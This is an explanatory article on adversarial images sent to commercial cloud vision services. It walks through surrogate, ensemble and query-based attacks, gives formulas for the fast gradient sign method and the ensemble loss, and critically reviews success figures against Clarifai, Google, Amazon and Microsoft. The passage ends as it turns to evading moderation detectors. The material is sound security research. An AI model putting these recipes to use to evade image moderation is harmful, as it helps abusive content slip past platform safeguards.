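# Adversarial images against commercial cloud vision services whose models and labels are unknown

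## Cloud vision services and attacks prepared on other models

A cloud vision service, such as Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition or Clarifai, is a commercial system that takes an image over the internet and returns labels, detected objects, moderation verdicts or text. Customers pay per image and use the answers to sort photo archives, find pictures by keyword or screen uploads for pornography and violence. The provider keeps the model on its own servers, so customers see little beyond the images they send and the answers they receive.

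An adversarial image has been altered so that a model misidentifies what it shows but a person does not. Computing one normally requires access to the model's internals. Since 2016 researchers have avoided this requirement by altering images to fool models that anyone can download, most of them trained on ImageNet (a large public collection of labelled photographs), and then sending the same images to paid services. The measured error rate depends partly on how researchers count errors, because the services do not return results in the same form as ImageNet models.

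### What a service returns

A standard ImageNet classifier assigns probabilities that sum to 1 across a thousand fixed categories, and its answer is the category with the highest probability. A cloud service instead returns a list of labels. According to AWS's *DetectLabels* reference page, Amazon Rekognition accepts a JPEG or PNG file and returns labels for objects, events and concepts, each with a confidence in per cent. It adds more general "parent" labels, so that a car also yields "Vehicle" and "Transportation", and it leaves out anything below 55% unless the customer sets another threshold. In one of Amazon's examples, the service correctly labels a coastal picture "lighthouse" at 98.5%, "rock" at 79.2% and "sea" at 75.1%. In another, it labels a single flower "flower", "plant" and "tulip", each at 99.0562%, so no single label has the highest confidence.

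For each label, Google's vision service returns a description, a score from 0 to 1 and a "topicality" value for how relevant the label is to the picture, according to Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* page. Other functions of the service draw boxes around objects, read text, or grade an image for adult and violent content from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Firebase's *Image Labeling* guide, written for app developers who use Google's labelling model, gives a sample answer with eight labels, including "sport venue", "stadium", "soccer specific stadium" and "sports", and scores between 0.89 and 0.99. The scores add up to about 7.6, so they cannot be the probabilities of competing answers. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) also notes that some cloud models return confidence scores that have no correlation from one class to the next. In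 an ImageNet classifier, lowering the probability of one category must raise that of others, whereas a service with separate scores can drop "tulip" and keep "flower" and "plant", or return a wrong label next to a right one.

The list of possible labels may be secret. The Firebase guide reports more than 10,000 labels and gives about sixty examples. In 2018, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* described Google Cloud Vision as having "no published enumeration of labels". On 16 July 2021, AWS (2021) announced that customers could now view the complete list for Rekognition. A published list shows an attacker which labels the service can return, but it reveals nothing about the model that assigns them.

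The model behind a cloud service also changes over time. Rekognition's responses include a version number for the labelling model, and Google says it uses verbal grades to keep results stable when it upgrades its models. A test of a cloud service therefore covers only the model the provider was running at the time.

### Adversarial images and the size of the change

Write x for the original image, as a list of N pixel values between 0 and 255 (a colour image has three per pixel), and x′ for the altered one. The perturbation is the difference, δ = x′ − x. Let f(x) be the label that a model gives to x, and y the correct label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, define the two goals an attacker may have:

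- an untargeted attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ y, whatever the wrong label is;
- a targeted attack succeeds if f(x′) = t, where t is a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

Both definitions require x′ to be close to x. They also assume that f(x) = y, because if the model already misclassifies x, an error on x′ doesn't show that the attack worked.

The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, give as

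x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

Here J is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Its gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss, and the method moves each value by ε in the direction that increases it. Iterative versions take many small steps instead of one large one. All of these methods use the gradient, and the attacker needs the model's parameters to compute it.

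When the target model is hidden, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate (some papers say "substitute"), a stand-in model that the attacker can inspect. This relies on transferability, the observation that images which fool one model often fool another. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of images that transfer anywhere from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the dataset. An ensemble attack tries to improve the odds by computing one perturbation against several surrogates at once, on the reasoning that an image which fools all of them is more likely to fool one more.

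Papers measure closeness in two main ways:

L∞(x, x′) = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

RMSD(x, x′) = √( (1/N) · Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and an L∞ budget ε limits that distance. Liu and colleagues use root mean square deviation (RMSD), which is the typical size of the change across all pixel values.

An image with four pixel values shows how L∞ distance and RMSD relate. If the values change by +16, −16, +16 and −16, the L∞ distance is 16, and the RMSD is also 16 because every squared change is 256. If they change by +16, −8, +4 and 0, the L∞ distance is still 16, but the squared changes (256, 64, 16 and 0) average 84, so the RMSD falls to about 9.2. Under an L∞ budget of 16, no squared change can exceed 256, so their average can't either, and the RMSD is at most 16. Any image with an RMSD above 16 has therefore exceeded the budget. An RMSD of 16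 or less doesn't show that an image is within the budget, because changes of +32, 0, 0 and 0 also have an RMSD of 16, with an L∞ distance of 32. The fast gradient sign method changes almost every value by the full ε, so its RMSD is close to ε.

### When the attacker trained the hosted model

Tests on commercial machine-learning services differ in who trained the model and in how the attacker uses its outputs. Li and colleagues distinguish "self-trained" classifiers, which are trained on data the client uploads, from classifiers that the provider trains on its own data. Early results that people cite as attacks on Amazon and Google involved self-trained classifiers.

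The main example comes from Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They registered with MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks for customers over the internet, and uploaded the 50,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. After 36 hours, MetaMind gave them access to a classifier with a reported accuracy of 94.97%. They could send it images and get back one digit for each, but could not see the training algorithm, architecture or parameters.

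They then built a surrogate out of the service's own answers:

1. Collect a small starting set. In one run this was 150 MNIST test images, in another 100 digits that the researchers wrote on a laptop trackpad.
2. Send every image in the set to the service and record the label it returns.
3. Train a local neural network on these pairs.
4. For each image, work out how the local network's score for the recorded label responds to each pixel value, and make a new image by moving every value a fixed step (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1) according to the sign of that response.
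5. Add the new images to the set, which doubles it, and go back to step 2.

Six doublings turn 100 images into 6,400. The new images look odd as digits, but they lie in the directions in which the network's output varies most. The procedure is meant to trace where the service switches from one digit to another, and accuracy mattered less. The two surrogates reached only 81.20% and 67.00% on MNIST, well below what a good digit classifier achieved even then.

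Papernot and colleagues then applied the fast gradient sign method to the 10,000 MNIST test images. At ε = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the MetaMind model misread 84.24% of the images made with the first surrogate and 78.72% of those made with the trackpad surrogate. They also attacked models on Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Cloud Prediction API, two general services for training classifiers on uploaded data. For these attacks, the surrogate was a logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, and took 800 queries to train. The model hosted by Amazon misread 96.19% of the altered images and the one hosted by Google 88.94%. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was also a logistic regression, which Papernot and colleagues give as the reason for the very high rate. They could not find out what type of model Google used. *Transferability in Machine Learning*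 (2016), a companion paper, also reports attacks of this type on classifiers trained and hosted by the two companies.

These figures are not directly comparable with later ones. They count every misclassified image among the 10,000, including the 5 to 8% that, at the reported accuracies, the hosted model would have misclassified unaltered. The perturbations are also very large. An ε of 0.3 is 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, nearly five times a budget of 16. A change that large leaves a white digit on a black background legible but would badly damage the look of a photograph.

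Papernot and colleagues present this attack as needing no knowledge of the training data. The trackpad run supports them, since a surrogate that started without any MNIST images did almost as well. Liu and colleagues object that the attacker still controlled the training and test sets. Both are right, because the algorithm did not need the 50,000 images, but the researchers had uploaded them and so knew exactly what the model had learned from. More importantly here, they knew the ten possible labels. The service returned one label per image, so a 3 labelled as an 8 was clearly an error.

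### When the attacker refines the image through queries

When a provider trains its own model, the attacker no longer controls the training data or the labels, but can still send images and see the results. A query-based attack uses those results to improve a single image. It sends many slightly different versions, estimates from the returned scores which direction of change helps, takes a step in that direction and repeats. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) estimates the gradient this way and reports the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, although the service returned at most ten classes, with scores that had no clear interpretation.

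Papernot and colleagues also queried their targets, but they did so to train a surrogate that could then produce any number of adversarial images. A query-based attack in the narrower sense starts over with each image, and earlier methods needed on the order of millions of queries for a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier. The queries give the attacker feedback. If the provider's preprocessing blurs the perturbation away, the scores don't change and the attacker tries something else.

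### When the attacker sends finished images

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on surrogate models and sends the finished image to the provider's model, without using the answer to refine the image. Researchers testing such an attack read the answer only to measure whether the attack worked. Kurakin and colleagues call this scenario "black box without probing", in which the attacker has to make images that fool most models and hope that the target is among them. Liu and colleagues tested a transfer attack in 2016 by sending images computed on ImageNet models to Clarifai, and most tests on commercial services since then have used the same approach.

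The attacker does not know the service's architecture. Papernot and colleagues concluded that the surrogate's architecture had a limited effect on success, but their own local tests on MNIST cast some doubt on this. At ε = 0.4, between 43.48% and 75.74% of images transferred, depending on which of nine surrogates was used, and the surrogate that copied the target's architecture had the highest rate. A commercial service may also use more than one network. Li and colleagues note that moderation services can combine a classifier with object detection, image segmentation and, in complicated cases, human judgement.

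The training data are hidden too. Kurakin and colleagues describe attackers who have a good chance of success because they train their surrogate on the target's dataset or on other data from the same distribution. Nobody outside the company knows how closely a commercial model's training photographs resemble ImageNet, so an attacker whose surrogate was trained on ImageNet cannot tell whether they have this advantage.

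The service also preprocesses the file before the network receives it. It has to decode the image, will usually resize it, and may crop or compress it. Amazon documents that it rotates JPEG files according to the orientation stored in them, but an attacker cannot count on having a full account of the pipeline. Preprocessing matters because adversarial perturbations are often fragile, so a provider that shrinks every upload to save computing time may weaken an attack unintentionally. Researchers have also proposed JPEG compression and median filtering as defences, and Kurakin and colleagues report that the winning defence in their 2017 competition worked by removing noise from the image.

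Not knowing the label space, the full set of labels a model can return, makes it hard to tell whether an attack succeeded as well as to choose a target. Suppose an attacker takes a photograph of a daisy and pushes it towards ImageNet's category for one breed of terrier. The service used to return "flower", "plant" and "daisy", and now returns "plant", "dog" and "grass". An untargeted attack is supposed to remove the correct label, but "plant" is correct and is still there. A targeted attack is supposed to produce the terrier label, and "dog" is either a hit or a near miss, depending on whether the service has a label for that breed, which the attacker may be unable to check. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of four commercial platforms, named these difficulties the "multiple returns problem" and the "label inconsistency problem". By then researchers had been publishing success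 rates against such services for more than five years, each using their own rule for what counted as success.

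## The first test: ImageNet perturbations sent to Clarifai in 2016

Clarifai sold a ready-made service that returned labels for any photograph. Unlike Papernot and colleagues, who had uploaded the training images themselves, Liu and colleagues knew neither the service's training data nor its type of model. They describe their work as the first to report that both untargeted and targeted attacks succeeded against an online service under these conditions.

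Liu and colleagues describe the Clarifai test in one short section near the end of their paper. They reused images from their experiments on public models, so those experiments determined which surrogates the images came from and how distorted they were. Those experiments also provide the only comparisons for checking the Clarifai figures, because Liu and colleagues report sending the service only the original photographs and the adversarial images.

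### Images computed on one model

Liu and colleagues downloaded five networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which share a design but differ in number of layers, and two networks of other designs, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They drew 100 photographs at random from those in the ImageNet validation set that all five networks classified correctly. They chose a target label for each photograph by hand, picking one far in meaning from the true label.

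To make a targeted image on a single model, they looked for the x′ that minimises

−log p(t | x′) + λ · d(x, x′).

Here p(t | x′) is the probability that the model assigns to the target label t, and the first term falls to zero as it approaches 1. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises the distance d between the altered image and the original. The search starts from the original image and takes 100 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value. After 100 steps the loss had stopped falling.

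Liu and colleagues ran the search without the distance penalty (λ = 0). The image stays fairly near the original because the search begins there and each step is limited. The learning rate controls the size of the steps, so it largely determines how distorted the image becomes. With a learning rate of 0.125, untargeted images had an RMSD of only 1.2 to 1.6, and the other models still classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. With a learning rate of 4, the RMSD rose to about 23, and the other models classified only 5% to 39% correctly. The researchers used the higher rate, and their images have no fixed limit on distortion such as the L∞ limits in later papers.

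Targeted images, by contrast, rarely received their target labels from models other than the one on which Liu and colleagues had computed them. That model gave every image its target label, but the others did so for only 0% to 4% of the images. The rate was still at most 11% when the target only had to be among a model's five highest-scored labels. Stronger perturbations did not help. Across the twenty pairs of different models, the average matching rate (the share of images that the other model assigned to the target label) was 1.55% at an RMSD of about 23 and 1.5% at about 31.

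### The ensemble objective

To carry the target label over to a model they had not used, Liu and colleagues turned to an ensemble attack, which minimises

−log( Σᵢ αᵢ · pᵢ(t | x′) ) + λ · d(x, x′).

The terms are:

- pᵢ(t | x′), the probability that surrogate i assigns to the target label;
- αᵢ, the weight of surrogate i, with all weights adding up to 1 (Liu and colleagues used four surrogates with equal weights, so each αᵢ is 1/4);
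- the sum, which is then the average probability of the target label across the surrogates;
- the negative logarithm, which is zero when every surrogate is certain of the target and grows without limit as the average falls towards zero;
- λ · d(x, x′), the same distance penalty as before, again left out.

The untargeted version replaces the first term with −log(1 − Σᵢ αᵢ · pᵢ(y | x′)), which shrinks as the average probability of the correct label y goes down.

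Because the probabilities are averaged before taking the logarithm, the loss can be low even when one surrogate is hardly affected. Suppose three surrogates give the target a probability of 0.97 and the fourth gives it 0.01. The average is 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the attacker took the logarithm for each model first and averaged afterwards, the loss would be about 1.17, and the optimization would put much more weight on changing the fourth model's output. Liu and colleagues found that some images didn't receive the target label even from the surrogates used to compute them, which they attribute to the lack of "direct supervision" on any individual model.

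At each of its 100 steps, the attack computed a separate Adam update for each of the four surrogates and applied the sum to the image. The learning rate was 8 for each surrogate, twice the setting for a single model. The resulting targeted images had an RMSD of about 30 to 31.

Researchers kept using ensembles but changed what they averaged. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) credits Liu and colleagues with showing that several surrogates improve transfer, but it combines the models' logits, the raw scores a network computes before turning them into probabilities. According to *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), all the earlier attacks in its comparison also combine logits. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that averaging predictions did not improve every attack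 method. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues used one-step fast gradient methods on an ensemble, their targeted images received the intended label at most 1% of the time.

### Tests with one model held out

Liu and colleagues checked whether the ensemble images would fool a model that wasn't used to make them. They left out each of the five networks in turn, computed the images on the other four, and tested them on the one left out.

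| Model held out | RMSD of targeted images | Matching rate on the held-out model | Matching rates on the four surrogates | Untargeted images the held-out model still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 30.68 | 38% | 70–97% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 30.76 | 43% | 69–98% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 30.26 | 46% | 77–99% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 31.13 | 24% | 63–78% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 29.70 | 11% | 83–99% | 5% |

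Matching rates of 11% to 46% are far above the single-model maximum of 4%. The untargeted images fooled the held-out model at least 94% of the time, with an RMSD of only about 17.

The three highest targeted rates were for the ResNets. When Liu and colleagues held out one ResNet, the other two stayed in the ensemble, so the attacker had surrogates with the target's basic design. The rates were 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet, which had no similar designs in the ensemble. *On Success and Simplicity* (2020) later criticised the field's habit of testing targeted attacks in easy scenarios and added an ensemble test with little similarity between the models. The VGG-16 and GoogLeNet rates are the better guide to Clarifai, because Liu and colleagues did not know its architecture.

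*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) tested ensembles against models trained on other pictures and other classes, including bird species, car models and aircraft types. Within an L∞ limit of 10, perturbations made with an ensemble of four ImageNet networks transferred better overall than those made with VGG-16 alone. An ensemble therefore seems to help even when the attacked model wasn't trained on ImageNet, though the tests were untargeted and counted any loss of accuracy.

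### Gradients that differ and boundaries that align

Liu and colleagues also looked for a geometric reason why attacks that seek any wrong answer transfer easily between models, while attacks that seek a chosen answer rarely do. For each photograph, they measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients of each pair of their five models, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The averages for pairs of different models were between 0.01 and 0.04. The change that most quickly raises VGG-16's loss is therefore almost unrelated to the one that most quickly raises ResNet-152's, and on this evidence alone we would expect little transfer.

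They then took one photograph, of an anemone fish, and mapped the labels that each model gave to altered versions of it. The map is a plane with the original at the centre. One axis follows VGG-16's gradient and the other a random direction at right angles to it. Each model labels the picture correctly only in an area around the centre, and the edges of these areas, the decision boundaries, lie close together for all five models. They are also nearer to the centre along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. Therefore, even though the other models' gradients point in different directions, a perturbation computed on VGG-16 that moves the picture out of the correct area for one model tends to do the same for the others, which is enough for an untargeted attack.

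A targeted attack also has to reach the area of one particular label. No model assigned more than 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels anywhere on the plane, so nearly all possible targets were absent from it. Liu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the fast gradient methods, which search along a single line, failed. They drew another map along a targeted direction that they had computed on every model except ResNet-101. The four surrogates' areas for the target label overlapped and had nearly the same centre. ResNet-101 had a smaller area around that centre, so an image there can receive the target label from a model the attacker never used.

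The cosines are averages over the test photographs, but the maps show a single picture, so the account of the boundaries is closer to an illustration than a measurement. The wrong labels give it some support. When two models both misclassified an untargeted image computed on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label in roughly 13% to 40% of cases, far more often than if each had erred independently among the 999 wrong labels.

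### What Clarifai returned

Liu and colleagues sent Clarifai the 100 original photographs and 400 adversarial images, of which 200 were targeted and 200 untargeted. In each group, 100 images were computed on VGG-16 alone and 100 on an ensemble. For the targeted images, the ensemble was every model except ResNet-152.

| Images sent to Clarifai | Surrogates | Average RMSD | Labels irrelevant to the true content | Labels close to the target |
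|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 targeted | VGG-16 | 23.59 | 57% | 2% |
| 100 targeted | ensemble | 30.68 | 76% | 18% |
| 100 untargeted | VGG-16 | 22.51 | "most" transferred | not applicable |
| 100 untargeted | ensemble | 17.17 | "most" transferred | not applicable |

All four averages are higher than an L∞ budget of 16 would allow.

In one published example, Clarifai labelled a photograph of rose hips "fruit", "fall", "food", "little" and "wildlife". Liu and colleagues altered the photograph, aiming for the label "stupa" (a domed Buddhist monument), and Clarifai labelled the result "Buddha", "gold", "temple", "celebration" and "artistic". "Stupa" is not among the new labels, but "Buddha" and "temple" are clearly related to it, and none of the five refers to fruit. When the attacker and the service don't share labels, a targeted attack can't produce a clearer result than this.

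In another example, Clarifai labelled an image of a mongoose "fox", "rodent", "predator", "fur" and "park". The target was "maillot", a swimsuit, but Clarifai labelled the altered image "motley", "shape", "horizontal", "abstract" and "bright". The attack removed the animal labels but produced none related to swimwear, so an image like this can count towards the 57% or 76% but not the 2% or 18%.

The ensemble images had much less targeted effect on Clarifai than on ResNet-152, a public ImageNet model. Liu and colleagues had tested the same 100 images locally on ResNet-152, which ranked the target label first for 38% of them and in its top five for 87%. The top-five figure is arguably the closer comparison because Clarifai returns a list of labels, but Clarifai returned a label even close to the target for only 18% of the images.

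Later papers tend to mention the test without its figures. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports that Liu and colleagues "successfully conducted" the attack, and *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* refers to a "high success rate". That rate fits the 76% of images whose labels became irrelevant, but not the 18% whose labels came close to the chosen target, although all the images came from a targeted attack.

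### Judging the labels by eye

Liu and colleagues state that they computed all the Clarifai figures "based on a subjective measure". They don't report how many people judged the labels, what rule they followed or whether they knew which surrogates an image came from. Some of the published examples could be judged either way. For an altered photograph of broccoli aimed at "hamster", Clarifai returned "bird", "bright", "texture", "animal" and "decoration". A judge could count this as a match because of "animal" or reject it because of "bird". For an altered French bulldog aimed at "kite", which in ImageNet is the bird of prey, Clarifai returned "visuals", "feather", "wing", "pet" and "print". "Feather" and "wing" suit a bird, but "pet" still suits the dog.

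The judges were also lenient with the original images. Liu and colleagues counted Clarifai's labels as correct for all 100, including an Old English sheepdog labelled "poodle" and "retriever", and a broom for which the five printed labels were "dust", "brick", "rustic", "stone" and "dirty". This is reasonable for a service with its own vocabulary, but it means that an answer could count as correct before the attack without naming the main object. It is unclear how much such an answer then had to change to count as "irrelevant".

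The paper prints only five labels per image, but Clarifai returned more. In sample replies dated 22 November 2016, the month the paper first appeared, Clarifai lists twenty labels for each picture. For a photograph of a train, the scores run from 0.999 for the first label, "train", to 0.923 for the twentieth, "terminal". If "fruit" had dropped from first place to eighth in the rose hip example, the printed list would look the same, but a customer searching an archive for fruit would probably still find the picture. Liu and colleagues do not say how far down the list they looked.

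A less subjective measurement soon became possible. Clarifai's *Prediction Parameters* page includes a sample request from June 2017 that returns scores only for named labels. A researcher could use such requests to compare the score for "fruit" before and after the attack, without having to judge which labels were relevant. The same page explains how to request a model's full list of labels, from which an attacker could pick targets that the service can return.

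### How firm the 2% and 18% are

With only 100 images in each set, chance alone leaves a wide margin. For k successes among n images, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson method gives the 95% interval

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

The interval is 0.6% to 7.0% for 2 out of 100, and 11.7% to 26.7% for the ensemble's 18 out of 100. The ensemble's interval is wide, but the two don't overlap.

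Both sets also came from the same photographs and targets, which makes the comparison stronger than two separate samples would. Liu and colleagues don't report which photographs succeeded in both sets. The case least favourable to the ensemble would be no overlap, with 18 photographs succeeding only with the ensemble and 2 only with VGG-16. Even then, if the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 times in 10,000, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

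These calculations assume the judgements are correct. If a stricter judge had rejected a third of the ensemble's 18 matches, 12 would remain and the interval would run from 7.0% to 19.8%. But lenient judging is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the ensemble and VGG-16. The 100 VGG-16 images had the same targets, and Clarifai gave more than half of them irrelevant labels, any of which might have resembled a target by accident, yet only 2 images were judged to match. Unless the judges applied a looser standard to the ensemble images, accidental resemblance accounts for very few of the ensemble's 18 matches.

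### Distortion as a competing explanation

The targeted ensemble images were made with different surrogates from the VGG-16 images and were also more distorted. Their average RMSD was 30.68, 30% higher than the VGG-16 images' 23.59, and a more distorted image is harder for any model to classify. Liu and colleagues didn't send Clarifai two sets with equal distortion, so we can't tell from its answers alone whether the surrogates or the distortion caused a difference in results.

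Their local experiments make distortion an unlikely cause of the rise from 2% to 18% in labels close to the target. When they raised the RMSD of targeted VGG-16 images from 23.59 to 31.50, slightly above that of the ensemble images, the matching rates on the other four models stayed between 1% and 2%. Clarifai might have responded differently, particularly under the looser criterion of a "close" label, but the simplest reading is that using several surrogates produced most of the rise.

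The rise from 57% to 76% in irrelevant labels is harder to attribute to the ensemble, because any disruption counts here and any kind of distortion can disrupt a classifier. Liu and colleagues measured this effect locally by adding Gaussian noise, random changes computed without any model, to the same 100 photographs, making 100 noisy versions of each at every noise level. All five models had classified the originals correctly, so every error below comes from the noise.

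| RMSD of the noise | ResNet-152 errors | ResNet-101 errors | ResNet-50 errors | VGG-16 errors | GoogLeNet errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.59 | 16.9% | 14.5% | 21.7% | 26.4% | 33.2% |
| 28.01 | 21.1% | 21.0% | 28.3% | 34.7% | 45.1% |
| 32.32 | 26.4% | 29.1% | 38.0% | 41.5% | 54.9% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that noise is a poor way to make adversarial images, which is true of their local models. Untargeted VGG-16 images with a slightly lower RMSD of 22.51 caused errors in 78% to 95% of cases on the other networks. But the table also shows how often a perturbation of this size causes errors without any attack. Interpolating between its rows suggests that an increase in RMSD from 23.59 to 30.68 would add 7 to 18 percentage points to the error rate, depending on the model. The difference at Clarifai was 19 points. Distortion could account for a good part of that difference, though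 the figures aren't directly comparable because an error by an ImageNet model isn't the same as a list of irrelevant labels.

Some of Clarifai's answers also suggest that the service was responding to the visible disturbance. The paper and its appendix print labels for eighteen adversarial images. Eight of these lists include "illustration", "print", "art", "artistic", "abstract" or "graphic", and none of the lists for the eighteen originals do. The model may simply be classifying heavily altered photographs as prints or drawings. Other explanations are possible, since Clarifai's own sample replies include a picture with labels such as "blur", "art", "abstract" and "illustration", and some of the attack's targets, such as "comic book", would fit such labels anyway.

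Liu and colleagues do not report sending Clarifai any images with random noise, so we don't know how many of the 57 or 76 irrelevant answers the service would also have given for equally strong random changes. Among their untargeted images, the ensemble images were less distorted than the other method's, with an average RMSD of 17.17 against 22.51. A higher error rate for the ensemble images would at least have been clear evidence in favour of that method, but Liu and colleagues give the rate for both sets only as "most".

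### A weak single-model baseline

The 2% for VGG-16 reflects the loss function as well as the number of surrogates. Liu and colleagues used cross-entropy loss, which maximises the logarithm of the target label's probability. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) shows that with this loss the target's lead over other labels grows quickly in the first few steps and then levels off. Images made with a loss that keeps raising the target's logit transferred much better from ResNet-50 to VGG-16. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), images computed with the logit loss on ResNet-50 alone reached their target in 9.1% to 70.0% of attempts, depending on the model attacked.

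VGG-16 is a particularly poor surrogate for targeted attacks with cross-entropy. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) measured an average success rate of 0.2% for this combination and raised it to 10.2% with a newer method, still using a single surrogate. The 4% ceiling in local tests was therefore due to the methods available in 2016. The ensemble clearly beat cross-entropy on VGG-16 at Clarifai, but the test can't show how much better it would be than a stronger attack on one model.

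## Noise and simple image changes as a comparison

The Clarifai test had no control, so it can't show how many labels random noise would have changed. From 2017, other researchers sent commercial services images altered with noise, rotation or a loss of colour. Many of them presented these changes as attacks in their own right. The changes need no surrogate model, so the results also show how easily a service's answers change when the perturbation isn't computed against any model.

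### Impulse noise on Google Cloud Vision

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested 100 ImageNet photographs through the service's demonstration website. They added impulse noise, which sets a random share of the pixel values, called the noise density, to either 0 or 255. They recorded Google's labels for each original photograph, then sent a version with a low density of noise. If the new labels were not completely different, they raised the density a step and tried again.

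This rule is stricter than a top-1 change, which only requires a different highest-scored label. Even so, an average noise density of 14.25% was enough, and at the highest density the attack worked on every photograph. Google's top label became "biology" for a teapot and "bird" for an airplane. Hosseini and colleagues judged for themselves whether the new labels were related to the picture, and they give no rule for this.

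Across 40 photographs of faces, Google stopped detecting the face at an average noise density of 23.8%. It also read none of the words in a noisy image of text that a person could still read easily. Gaussian noise gave "similar results", but the paper reports no rates for it.

Impulse noise is a large change by the measure that Liu and colleagues used. For a pixel value x and a density p, the average squared change is

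p · (x² + (255 − x)²) / 2.

The mean squared change is smallest for mid-grey, at about 16,256p for noise density p, and twice as large for black or white. At a density of 14.25%, the RMSD is between 48 and 68, depending on the picture. The images that Liu and colleagues sent to Clarifai had average RMSDs of 17 to 31, and even the lightest noise in the Google test has an RMSD of at least 28. The Google test provides little evidence about perturbations within an L∞ budget of 16, whose RMSD can't exceed 16.

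Hosseini and colleagues also filtered the noisy images before sending them, replacing damaged pixel values with averages of their neighbours. Google then returned "mostly the same outputs" as for the originals, but the paper gives no overall rate. In the one example with full lists, Google gave a photograph of a gazelle eight labels, from "mammal" at 92% to "antelope" at 83%. With noise, the list became "ecosystem", "leaf", "forest" and "flower". After filtering, all eight labels came back, each within one percentage point of its original score. The noisy image therefore still contained enough information to produce the original labels, and Google apparently did not filter out such noise in 2017.

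### Simple transformations at four providers

In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019), Goodman and Wei extended the comparison to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. They altered 100 ImageNet photographs of cats in four ways: Gaussian noise, impulse noise, rotation, and the removal of colour or of all but one colour channel. They also tried "image fusion", which blends the photograph with a detailed background picture. An alteration succeeded if the service's top label was not "cat".

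| Service | Unaltered cats without the correct label | Simple transformations | Image fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1% | 54% | 98% |
| Google | 3% | 98% | 98% |
| Microsoft | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Clarifai | 3% | 98% | 98% |

The second column matters most for Microsoft. Goodman and Wei describe counting errors among all 100 cat images, so Microsoft's rate would have been 42% on the unaltered images.

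The third column combines several kinds and strengths of change into one number. According to the text, both types of noise, with suitable settings, succeeded on nearly all images on every service except Amazon's. Goodman and Wei suspect that Amazon put more work into preprocessing. The image fusion rates are harder to interpret because the most successful blends consisted mainly of the background picture, and a service that labels the background has not clearly made a mistake, even if a person can still make out the cat.

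The heaviest impulse noise in this test was much lighter than the average that Hosseini and colleagues needed, yet it changed Google's top label for nearly every cat image. The two studies' different definitions of success probably explain much of the gap. Goodman and Wei count an image as a success if "cat" falls from first to second place, but Hosseini and colleagues do not. The test images were also different, and Google may have changed its model between the tests.

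This heaviest noise has an RMSD between 26 and 36 by the formula above, compared with 30.68 for Liu and colleagues' targeted ensemble images. Random noise of roughly that size therefore changed Clarifai's top label for almost all the cats. The two tests are years apart and count success differently, so one can't serve as the control for the other. But it would be unsafe to assume that noise alone would have left most of Clarifai's labels unchanged in 2016.

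### Rotated street views

Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images*, rotated 100 street-view photographs through a full circle in small steps and sent every version to Google. They measured how much of the original answer remained rather than counting successes.

Each original label gets a weight proportional to its confidence c, and the weights add up to 100. If a label returns with a lower confidence c′, its weight is multiplied by c′/c. If it returns with the same or higher confidence, its weight stays the same, and if it doesn't return, its weight becomes zero. (The printed equation adds the two confidences, but the worked example divides them.) The sum of the resulting weights is the "similarity index", and the error is 100 minus this index. In the worked example, five of eight labels return, which gives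 an index of 63.78 and an error of 36.22.

This measure uses the whole list and doesn't depend on a judge, but it gives no credit for a new label that is also correct. After rotation, one photograph's label changed from "landmark" to "architecture" and another's from "metropolitan area" to "architecture". "Architecture" may well be a correct label for a street scene. A high error in this test can therefore mean that Google described the picture in different words.

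Apte and colleagues found that small rotations removed some of the high-confidence labels and large rotations removed most of them. When they trained a network to detect the angle and turn the picture back, Google returned mostly the original labels. But the rotated pictures also had black padding, which the correction removed, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the angle from that of the padding.

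### Detectors for violence, politicians and pornography

A moderation service avoids much of this ambiguity because it returns a verdict. Li and colleagues collected 100 pictures each of violence, politicians and pornography, and tested them on the detectors of Baidu, Google, Alibaba, Amazon (AWS) and Microsoft (Azure). They first discarded every picture that a detector did not clearly flag. They counted an altered picture as a success only if the verdict changed completely, so a drop from "very likely" to "likely" on Google's verbal scale did not count.

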